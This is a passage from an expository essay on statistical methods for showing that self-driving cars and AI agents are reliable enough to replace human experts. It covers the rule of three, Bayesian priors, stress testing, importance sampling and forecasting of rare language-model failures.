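The best-known use of this reasoning is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016, when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. It calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

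That is the minimum for showing that the cars are no worse. Showing that they are better takes much longer, unless they are better by a wide margin. Suppose their true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 275 million miles, we would expect 3 deaths with human drivers and 2.4 with the cars, a difference that chance could easily hide. The expected difference grows in proportion to the miles, but the random variation in the count grows only with their square root, so a long enough record will eventually separate the two. Kalra and Paddock express this as:

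**n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − a))²**

Here *h* is the human rate and *a* is the AI's true rate. The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly approving a system no better than humans at 5%, and the 0.842 gives a system with the lower rate an 80% chance of passing. Showing a 20% improvement takes about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Without the 80% requirement it takes 5 billion miles, but the better system would have only an even chance of passing.

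| Miles needed (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than humans', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same formula creates a problem for RAND's moral argument. RAND's early-release scenario put cars on the road when they were 10% safer than people, but proving a 10% improvement in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving. Regulators who followed that advice would have to allow the cars without knowing whether they were 10% safer. Kalra herself called this an open question.

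Larger improvements are much easier to prove. If a car's true death rate is 80% below the human rate, the Poisson bounds give it an 87% chance of passing after about 580 million miles, with two deaths allowed. A commercial fleet could drive that far. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. But even with no deaths, 200 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the national rate.

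Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release. In a separate commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra observed that 10,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and called widespread deployment "the true test". This is a problem for supporters of the measured rate, because the public has to bear the risk while it is being measured. Expanding deployment in stages can reduce that risk. If a system has had no failures in *n* cases and its next stage is also *n* cases, the upper bound implies at most three expected failures in that stage. This may be acceptable for crashes that dent a bumper, but not for failures that could wipe out a hospital's records.

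### A fair human benchmark

A measured failure rate can justify replacing experts only if we also know the experts' own rate. Kalra and Paddock treated the death rate for human drivers as a known number, which made their results optimistic. That rate is an estimate, and it changes over time. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and were 1.20 in 2024.

When both rates are uncertain, a simple test can compare them directly. Suppose the AI and the engineers have each handled the same number of similar alerts. If their failure rates were equal, each severe failure would be as likely to come from one side as the other. If the engineers have made four severe errors and the AI none, the chance of a result that lopsided is 1 in 16, which falls short of 95% confidence. With five errors to none, the chance is 1 in 32, which meets that threshold. If the AI has made one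 severe error, the engineers must have made at least seven to meet it. Few organisations have recorded that many severe errors by their own experts.

In Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist*, a group from industry, insurance and universities set out what a fair comparison needs.

A fair comparison measures the AI and people under the same conditions, because an AI that handles easier cases will look better than the people who get the rest. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined one manufacturer's figures, in which cars using more automation crashed 43% less often than cars using less. The difference shrank to 10% after adjusting for how much of the driving was on freeways. Different conditions can also make an AI look worse. When one robotaxi service in San Francisco launched commercially, its cars moved to busier streets where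 the expected human crash rate was over 30% above the county average. In operations, an agent that handles daytime alerts would have an unfair advantage over engineers who take the difficult ones at night.

A fair comparison of self-driving cars with human drivers must define a crash the same way for both. Until 2025, US rules required self-driving companies to report even minor scrapes, which few people would report to the police. IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough for a typical driver to report. Counting only crashes that led to a tow is also misleading, because fleet operators collect cars that can no longer drive themselves, however slight the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The units must match too. A collision between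 two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi's crashes per mile with the number of crash events per mile on all roads makes human drivers look safer than they are. Nationally, the number of crashed vehicles per mile is about 1.8 times the number of crash events per mile.

According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The true human rate is therefore about twice the recorded one for all crashes, and one and a half times for injury crashes. Comparing an AI driver with the uncorrected rates underestimates its advantage, which is the safer mistake. In a hospital, the bias may go either way, because nobody knows how many tumours its radiologists miss or how many of its AI's failures go unnoticed. A fair comparison would check both with equal care.

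*Separate rates by severity.* A single rate for all failures mostly reflects the minor ones because they are so much more numerous.

Evaluators also have to choose which humans to compare the AI with. The average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Scanlon and his Waymo co-authors discuss a "model driver" benchmark that estimates the crash rate of someone sober, rested, attentive and cautious. The average is the right comparison for the moral argument, because a robotaxi replaces the drivers who are actually on the road. But a hospital deciding whether to replace its best radiologist with an AI should use that radiologist's record, not the profession's.

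Even with a good benchmark, an analyst can find a favourable result by trying many comparisons. The Waymo paper recommends publishing the benchmark, the outcomes and the reporting period before much mileage has accumulated. Waymo staff have already done part of this in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), which covers the 50 most populous US urban areas.

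### Why minor failures are a poor guide to severe ones

Suppose agent A has handled 10,000 alerts and made 200 ordinary errors but no severe ones. The engineers make ordinary errors in 4% of alerts and severe errors in 1 of 20,000. The company can be almost certain that A makes fewer ordinary errors than the engineers, but it knows only that A's severe error rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which is six times theirs. Suppose also that A's true severe error rate is twice the engineers'. The company could not infer this from A's excellent record on ordinary errors.

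Kalra and Paddock's figures make it tempting to rely on the common failures, because proving the crash rate takes 1.6 million miles, while proving the death rate takes 275 million. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes for this reason. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them.

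This argument is reasonable if the AI changes how often crashes happen but not what kind they are. Jang's study, which compares the mix of crash types and not their frequency, suggests that the kinds do differ. The share of single-vehicle crashes among driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human-driven ones, depending on the definitions used. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human figure. A language model classified the crash reports and got the type right in 74% of the cases Jang could check, but correcting for its errors made the single-vehicle result stronger.

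The injury figures are also hard to interpret because many of the driverless cars were empty. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones caused an injury, compared with 66% of the human ones, but just over half of those driverless vehicles had no passengers. When Jang counted only the occupied ones, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. A company that applied the human ratio of injuries to crashes would misjudge its fleet's injuries, and the size of the error would change as its taxis carried more passengers.

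The ratio favours the AI in these data, but it could easily go the other way for an agent that repairs servers. A tired engineer's typing errors and an agent's confident misreading of a backup policy have different causes, and software has no safeguard to limit the damage unless someone has built one. The checklist advises caution when extrapolating from minor crashes to severe ones, because different factors may cause them.

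### Inferring severe failures from near misses

Researchers can also learn about severe failures from near misses, without waiting for the failures to happen. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) describes the usual model, a pyramid with many near misses at the bottom, fewer crashes above them and a few deaths at the top. Researchers can collect thousands of near misses in the time it takes to see one serious crash.

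A common measure is *time to collision*, the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which they are closing. Two cars 15 metres apart and closing at 10 metres a second are 1.5 seconds from impact. *Extreme value theory* fits a curve to the closest calls and extends it to zero seconds, where a crash occurs. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) applies this method to sensor data from self-driving cars on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

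The difficulty lies in extending the curve. In one common version, if a near miss is anything below a threshold of *u* seconds:

**Chance that a near miss ends in a crash = (1 + ξ × u ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)**

The scale σ describes how far near misses typically fall below the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the most extreme ones become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). The invented figures below use a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.2 seconds.

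| Shape ξ | Of 100 near misses, number expected below 1 second | Chance that a near miss ends in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 8 | 1 in 1,800 |
| +0.1 | 11 | 1 in 270 |

A hundred near misses are too few to tell these three curves apart reliably, yet the crash rates they imply differ by a factor of almost 4,000. More data would narrow the range only if the curve keeps the same shape all the way to a crash, where observations are scarcest. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near misses are reliable for ranking how dangerous situations are, but not for estimating the absolute risk of a crash.

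Ranking versions of a system is still useful. If a new version of an agent proposes twice as many dangerous commands as the old one, a company has good reason to delay it, even if it can't say how many outages the new version would cause. Blocked commands and prescriptions that a pharmacist intercepts are the nearest equivalents to near misses outside driving, but they show only the failures that an existing safeguard caught. A wrongly cleared X-ray leaves no near miss to count, so the hospital would have to pay radiologists to reread a sample of the cleared films. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 were dangerously misread, they would have to reread 30,000 films without finding a dangerous mistake.

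## The case that operating experience alone proves too little

Rereading 30,000 X-rays is expensive, but a large hospital could do it. For the most dangerous failures, the acceptable rate may be so low that nobody could ever collect enough cases to show that a system meets it. People who take this view accept an operating record as evidence but deny that it is enough on its own to justify trusting a system whose failures could be catastrophic. They also want evidence from before deployment.

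### Targets too low to test

The usual example comes from aviation, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving this takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of non-stop flight by a single aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why such a strict target is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and the system is probably one of many critical systems on each aircraft. Their figures imply that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in its lifetime. Even if it never had a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be three per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target, so the fleet's entire service life would be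 far too short to show that the system meets it.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1991), reached the same conclusion by thinking about laboratory tests. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

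Most operational decisions need far less reliability than this. The table applies the rule of three to the company with 10,000 alerts a year and to a vendor that pools the records of 1,000 such companies.

| Severe failure rate to rule out | Alerts needed without a severe failure | One company | 1,000 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 18,000 | 54,000 | 5 years | 2 days |
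| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 300,000 years | 300 years |

The argument is therefore stronger when a failure could do more harm. Littlewood and Strigini themselves pointed out that people do some jobs so unreliably that even a moderately dependable machine would reduce the risk, and gave robotic surgery as a possible example.

### Why debugging and backups do not close the gap

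Developers can estimate a system's reliability by extrapolating from how fast it improves as they fix faults, but this method has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini showed this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 units and the estimate was 1,054. Total testing time had grown almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold.

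The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fix removes less risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the system.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs to a rate of one failure per billion hours. Even assuming that tests ran 1,000 times faster than real operation, finding the last bug alone would have taken between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program.

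Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority output decide. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, that chance could be as high as 1 in 100 per hour. To rule this out, testers would have to show that joint failures are rarer than the target for the whole system, which is the test they were trying to avoid. Using several AI models as backups for one another has the same weakness, and the study of fake legal images has shown how strongly their errors can overlap.

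### Updates, changing conditions and correlated cases

These arguments are decades old and assume that the system stays the same during the test, but AI systems often change. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, our company gets only 2,500 alerts per version, and the lowest upper bound it can put on the failure rate is about 1 in 830. A thousand such companies together would get 2.5 million alerts per version, just short of the three million needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in a million.

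Operating conditions also change. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for a different one. An agent with no recorded failures at an online shop in spring might fail in the Christmas rush.

The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent. A thousand alerts from one outage may be closer to one test than to a thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two unknowns, the failure rate and the chance that one failure immediately follows another. In one example, software passed 100,000 tests without failing. The 99% upper bound on the failure rate was about 1 in 21,000 if the tests were independent, but the worst-case bound was 1 in 10 once the assessor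 allowed for correlation.

Salako and Zhao also found that a growing record of success can eventually lower the confidence that an assessor can justify. This happens if the assessor has any doubt that the test results are independent and cannot believe that the software might be perfect. The tests may all have been easy, or whatever checks the results may be missing the failures. The second possibility is the silent failure problem again, so after a million apparently perfect decisions, a company should ask whether anybody would have noticed a bad one. A few early failures can help, because they rule out the possibility that every test was bound to have the same result.

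These worst-case results give the lowest confidence an assessor could justify, which may be far below the confidence a sensible person would have.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If the record cannot prove enough by itself, an assessor can use Bayes' theorem to combine it with what engineers knew beforehand. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

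The trouble is that nobody really knows the probability of every possible failure rate. Analysts often choose a convenient curve, and when the test produces few or no failures, the shape of that curve can largely determine the answer. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by asking for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues applied to self-driving cars, the assessor needs to state only a *partial prior*:

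**Before the test, the probability that the failure rate is at most ε is θ.**

Here ε is the engineers' goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and θ is the confidence that they have met it. The assessor also sets a lower limit on the rate, since even a car with perfect software can burst a tyre.

Infinitely many priors fit such a statement. The method searches them for the one that gives the lowest probability, after the test, that the failure rate is within the required bound *p*. If that probability is high enough, the system would also pass under any other prior that fits the statement.

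Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 1 says that the least favourable prior puts all the probability on just two failure rates. When the record is clean, these are:

- ε, with probability θ. The system has met its goal, but only just.
- A rate barely above *p*, with probability 1 − θ. The system is not good enough, but only just.

A terrible system would probably have failed during the test, so a clean record quickly rules it out. A system that only just misses the requirement is the hardest to tell apart from a good one.

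Let *c* now stand for the required confidence, not the catch rate. After *n* cases without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives:

**c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]**

It is easier to see what is happening in terms of odds. For small rates, (1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(n(p − ε)), so:

**c ÷ (1 − c) ≈ [θ ÷ (1 − θ)] × e^(n(p − ε))**

The test multiplies the odds that the assessor started with. Solving for *n* gives the number of clean cases needed:

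**n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ (p − ε)**

If *c* = 0.95, θ = 0.9 and ε = *p*/100, the logarithm is ln(2.11), or about 0.75, so *n* is about 0.75/*p*. This is a quarter of the 3/*p* that the rule of three requires. For the US death rate that RAND used, the requirement falls from 275 million miles to 69 million.

| Prior confidence θ that the rate is at most p/100 | Clean cases needed | Miles without a death |
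|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2/p | 476 million |
| 50% | 3.0/p | 273 million |
| 90% | 0.75/p | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The two mileage figures use different meanings of confidence. RAND's 95% is the classical kind behind the rule of three, which ignores prior beliefs. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the death rate is within the bound, given the record and the assessor's prior beliefs. This is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a system, but it is only as reliable as θ. An assessor who is 95% confident at the start needs no test, while one who is only 10% confident needs more miles than RAND asked for.

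Suppose our company's engineers can justify 90% confidence that an agent's severe failure rate is at most 1 in 50,000, which is agent B's true rate. With this method, they would need about 21,000 clean alerts instead of 54,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 18,000. Agent B's chance of passing would rise from 34% to 66%.

Confidence held before operation helps much less with the aviation target. Even with 90% confidence that the failure rate is 100 times lower than required, the airline would still need about 750 million flight hours without a failure. Over its whole lifetime, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft could raise the assessor's confidence only from about 94.5% to 95%, so almost all the confidence would have to exist before the first flight.

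### When failures occur, and what the log must record

The saving disappears quickly if the system fails. The least favourable prior then often puts the "good" system's failure rate at the floor, where failures are almost impossible, so each failure is strong evidence that the system is not good. Showing a death rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths takes 79 billion miles by Zhao and colleagues' method with θ = 0.9, but about 5 billion by RAND's.

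The evidence needed after a failure can also depend on whether the assessor knows what kind of failure it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry out its plan or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a real danger. If it has never failed, an assessor loses nothing by using a log that doesn't distinguish the two. But in one case, after a single failure, an assessor who knew its type needed about 10 trillion further clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who knew only that a failure had occurred.

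With weaker prior knowledge, no number of clean decisions would be enough. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would almost never miss a danger, a single miss may mean that this monitor is not a good one. A less detailed log can therefore make a system look safer, even when the assessor uses a method designed to be cautious. A hospital should record whether its AI missed a tumour or raised a false alarm, not just that it made an error.

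### Why fewer takeovers do not prove safety

Companies testing self-driving cars have far more data on takeovers, in which the safety driver or the car itself ends autonomous driving, than on serious crashes. The takeover rate has tended to fall as the technology improves. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's takeover data and found that forecasts from these models could help a company plan its testing.

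In the 2020 paper, however, Zhao and colleagues argue that the same trend does not prove safety. Takeovers depend on the driver as well as the car. Nervous drivers intervene when nothing is wrong, and inattentive ones miss dangers that happen to pass harmlessly. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more and watch it less, so takeovers could fall faster than the danger does. If regulators judged a company by its takeover rate, the company would also have a reason to reduce takeovers instead of crashes.

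Updates would be a problem even if the count were perfect. A downward trend over twenty versions does not mean that each version was better than the last. Passengers' safety depends on the newest version, which may be worse than the one before it, and the forecast would not reflect this until the car next failed.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that proposes repairs. If engineers rejected one proposal in ten in January and one in a hundred in June, the agent may have improved, or the engineers may have stopped reading closely. A company that relied on this trend to decide when to end review would not know which had happened.

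### Carrying evidence across a change

Discarding the whole record after every update would waste evidence, but it would be reckless to credit the new version with all of it. Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the method again searches for the least favourable prior.

Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to pass in the earlier example. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further testing. At 99%, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor was 90% confident in the old version's design but has only the comparison as evidence for the new one. Adding more miles from the old version eventually increases the number the new version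 needs, because the better the old version looks, the more the small doubt about the comparison matters.

Changing the conditions instead of the software gives a similar result. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and is about to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure counted for as much as about 120 such summer scenarios. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving hardly helped, because it didn't reduce the assessor's doubt about whether summer was more dangerous. The paper leaves software updates for future work.

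Developers who fix a fault often restart the count of clean cases from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, build on an older finding that it is more cautious to keep the record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Suppose the aim is a 99% chance of handling the next 46 cases correctly. With a conventional prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, the software needs 4,602 cases if none fail, or 9,229 in total if one fails. A team that restarts the count after an early failure could therefore finish thousands of cases too soon.

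When Salako and Muhammad kept only part of that prior and searched for the worst case, the totals rose to as many as 46,861 and 62,567. Even these totals are based on the assumption that the fix did no harm, and retraining may change a model in far more ways than correcting one line changes a program.

### Expanding in stages

Nobody can test a system on the road for a century before using it, so some researchers would gather the missing evidence gradually during deployment. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose allowing a car onto the road when its expected safety is acceptable, even if its true safety is still uncertain, as long as feedback from its use quickly reduces that uncertainty. Traditional safety engineering assumes instead that the first unit sold is already safe enough.

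*Confidence bootstrapping*, a method that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini published in 2022, quantifies this idea. It estimates the chance of getting through the next stage without a failure, rather than testing whether the failure rate is below some tiny bound. Each stage completed without a failure then justifies a longer one. Salako and Muhammad recommend the method for early rollout.

A simplified example shows how much prior confidence contributes. Suppose a company can justify 90% confidence that its agent will never fail severely during the rollout, but has no idea how often the agent would fail if that turns out to be wrong. Before the agent has handled any cases, the company can count on only a 90% chance of avoiding a severe failure. After *n* clean cases, the least favourable prior consistent with that confidence gives a 97% chance of getting through the next *n* without a severe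 failure, and a 93% chance of getting through the next 10*n*. Without any prior confidence, the chance of getting through the next *n* is only 5% if the failure rate is at the upper bound given by the rule of three.

This makes a rollout in small, growing stages much easier to defend than a sudden launch. But the calculation holds only while the agent and its work stay the same, and Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant updates. A vendor that expands to new customers and replaces its model at the same time would break both conditions.

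### Can anyone earn that much prior confidence?

However, 90% confidence in a machine-learned system is very hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems, after similar checks, turned out to be as good as their makers hoped. To be 95% sure from this history alone that the share was at least 90%, an assessor would need 29 comparable systems, all of which had met the goal. Proving by experience that each had a failure rate below *p*/100 would take 300/*p* cases without a failure for each system, about 400 times the length of the test that the prior was meant to shorten. Language-model agents haven't been doing this work long enough to have such a history.

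Zhao and colleagues would pair the learned part of the car with a simpler safety system that engineers can check by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They do not expect the confidence to come mainly from the learned part. They still conclude that finding priors strong enough for the reliability people want from self-driving cars "requires investigation".

The equivalent for a server agent might be an ordinary program that refuses to delete the last copy of any data, whatever the agent decides. Engineers could test such a program thoroughly and might reasonably be 90% confident in it, but that confidence would apply only to data deletion. A simple check that would catch a wrongly cleared X-ray is much harder to devise, because recognising the tumour is the difficult part of the job.

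## The case for searching for failures and forecasting their frequency

An assessor who needs strong confidence in a system before deployment has no operating record to rely on. Supporters of deliberately searching for failures propose causing them in tests, estimating how often the same failures will occur in real use, and extrapolating to failures too rare to appear in the tests. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that developers need such estimates to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, what to fix first and where to put human overseers.

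### Making failures happen

*Fault injection* means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest responds. Testers might make a database return last week's figures, or have a backup report success when it has failed, and then watch what the agent does. The Princeton group tested agents this way, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) placed a single tool failure in a long run of successful calls to see whether a language model would treat it as worth explaining or pass over it. The result depended partly on how the model was prompted to respond, so a company should inject faults into its actual workflow, with the same prompts.

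*Scenario variation* changes the task but not the system. If an agent once wiped a disk because its name contained "temp", testers can rename other disks and see whether the agent wipes those too. *ProbeAgent* (2026) automates this. For each failure, it proposes what the agent did wrong, at what point, under which condition, and what it should have done instead. It then builds a new task, checks that the task is valid, and runs the agent on it to see whether the error recurs.

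Neither method easily reaches failures that need several things to go wrong in sequence. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for such sequences in a simulator. At each step, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a noisy sensor reading or another pilot's turn. The program receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for choosing disturbances that are unlikely in reality, so over many runs it moves towards the most probable failures. The penalty is needed because almost any system fails if the test is harsh enough. For example, the program could always cause a crash by making an oncoming car swerve into the tested car's lane when it is too late to brake.

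*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The researchers searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the likeliest near-collisions and gave the results to the developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor and searched for encounters in which only the new system failed. A company could compare two versions of an agent in the same way before an update.

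Later work applied the method to other systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) found more failures with it, and more likely ones, than with the methods they compared it to. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes its use on maritime systems.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a search that finds no failures does not prove a system is safe. Finding the most likely sequence of events leading to failure does not give the failure rate either. That sequence may have a probability of one in a billion, but a million equally likely sequences would add up to one in a thousand.

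### From finding a failure to estimating its rate

Finding a failure shows that it can happen. How much it matters depends on how often real use will produce it:

**Failure rate = how often the dangerous condition occurs × how often the system fails under it**

If an agent mishandles 20% of injected backup faults, and 1 in 5,000 real alerts involves such a fault, these failures will occur in 1 of 25,000 alerts. The 20% comes from the test, but the company has to get the 1 in 5,000 from its own logs.

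*Importance sampling* extends this idea to tests that mix many kinds of case. Testers deliberately choose more of the dangerous cases and then give each failure less weight to correct for this. If *p*(x) is the probability of case *x* in real use, *q*(x) is its probability in the test, and *f*(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then after *N* tests:

**Estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [p(x) ÷ q(x)] × f(x)**

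Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a company's alerts arrives during a backup, and its AI agent makes a severe error on 10% of those alerts and on no others. The severe failure rate is 1 in 10,000, but the company does not know this. If it tests the agent on 1,000 random alerts, it has only about a 10% chance of seeing even one severe failure.

The company instead runs a test of 1,000 alerts in which half arrive during a backup, and sees about 50 failures. Backup alerts are 500 times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A random test would need about 500,000 alerts to produce as many failures.

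This saving depends on knowing which alerts the agent is likely to fail on. If the agent also failed on one of the 500 ordinary alerts, that failure would have a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of a failure during a backup, and would raise the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 480. If the company had tested only backup alerts, it would have missed this failure and reported a precise but badly wrong figure. The estimate would also be too low by a factor of five if backups coincided with 1 in 200 alerts.

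In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in simple maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Errors clustered heavily. On one problem, about 82% of one model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7, and two other models had similar weak spots on other problems. The paper's search method exploits this clustering by sampling all versions equally at first, then repeatedly shifting the sampling towards those the model gets wrong. At best, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision.

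The results also show that models with nearly identical accuracy can fail at very different rates. On one problem, two models that both exceeded 99.9% accuracy had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a 2.4-fold difference. But Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to observe in the number of runs they could do. The search needs a few known failures to locate the others, and these are hardest to find in the safest systems.

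### Estimating failures that a search cannot find

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in very small language models by estimating how often inputs of a given kind would make a model produce a particular *token* (a word or part of a word). They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and established the true probabilities using about four billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, with which random sampling would probably not produce even the most common of these tokens.

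Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with *activation extrapolation*, which fits a statistical distribution to the numbers inside the model and extends it to the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat random sampling. They were still interested in extrapolation because it can work without any examples of the failure. They described a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the function as random.

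*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero because it never found an input that produced them. The paper's alternative splits a rare event into a series of steps that are each common enough to observe. If 1 in 10 samples reaches the first level of danger, 1 in 10 of those reaches the second, and so on for six levels, the final event has a probability of 1 in a million.

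On models as small as Wu and Hilton's, this method often did best when underestimates and overestimates were penalized equally. An older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A hospital would probably prefer the method that overestimates, because a false alarm only leads to some extra auditing, while an underestimate could lead to deaths.

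### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies harmful behaviour in commercial models, whereas earlier work studied single tokens in tiny ones. Its method starts from the *elicitation probability*, the probability that a language model produces a specified unwanted behaviour in response to a fixed input. For example, an agent that receives the same alert 10,000 times might propose deleting the only copy of some data three times. It would almost certainly pass a test that ran the alert once, but the elicitation probability of 3 in 10,000 shows how close it is to failing.

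The aim is to predict the highest elicitation probability among a large number of future inputs, which Jones and colleagues call the *worst-query risk*. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

**Score = −log(−log p)**

The score rises as *p* rises, and spreads out very small probabilities so that the highest ones tend to follow a regular pattern. Extreme value theory, which researchers also use to infer crash rates from near misses, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring above a level *s* falls in a nearly straight line when *s* is high:

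**log(share of inputs scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b**

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of *n* inputs, they find the score that only one input in *n* should exceed. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives:

**Forecast score = −(log n + b) ÷ a**

They then convert the score back into a probability. The invented figures below start from a test of 1,000 inputs. The fitted line gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 for the worst input in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for the worst input in 1,000.

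| Number of inputs | Score | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 1 in 49 |

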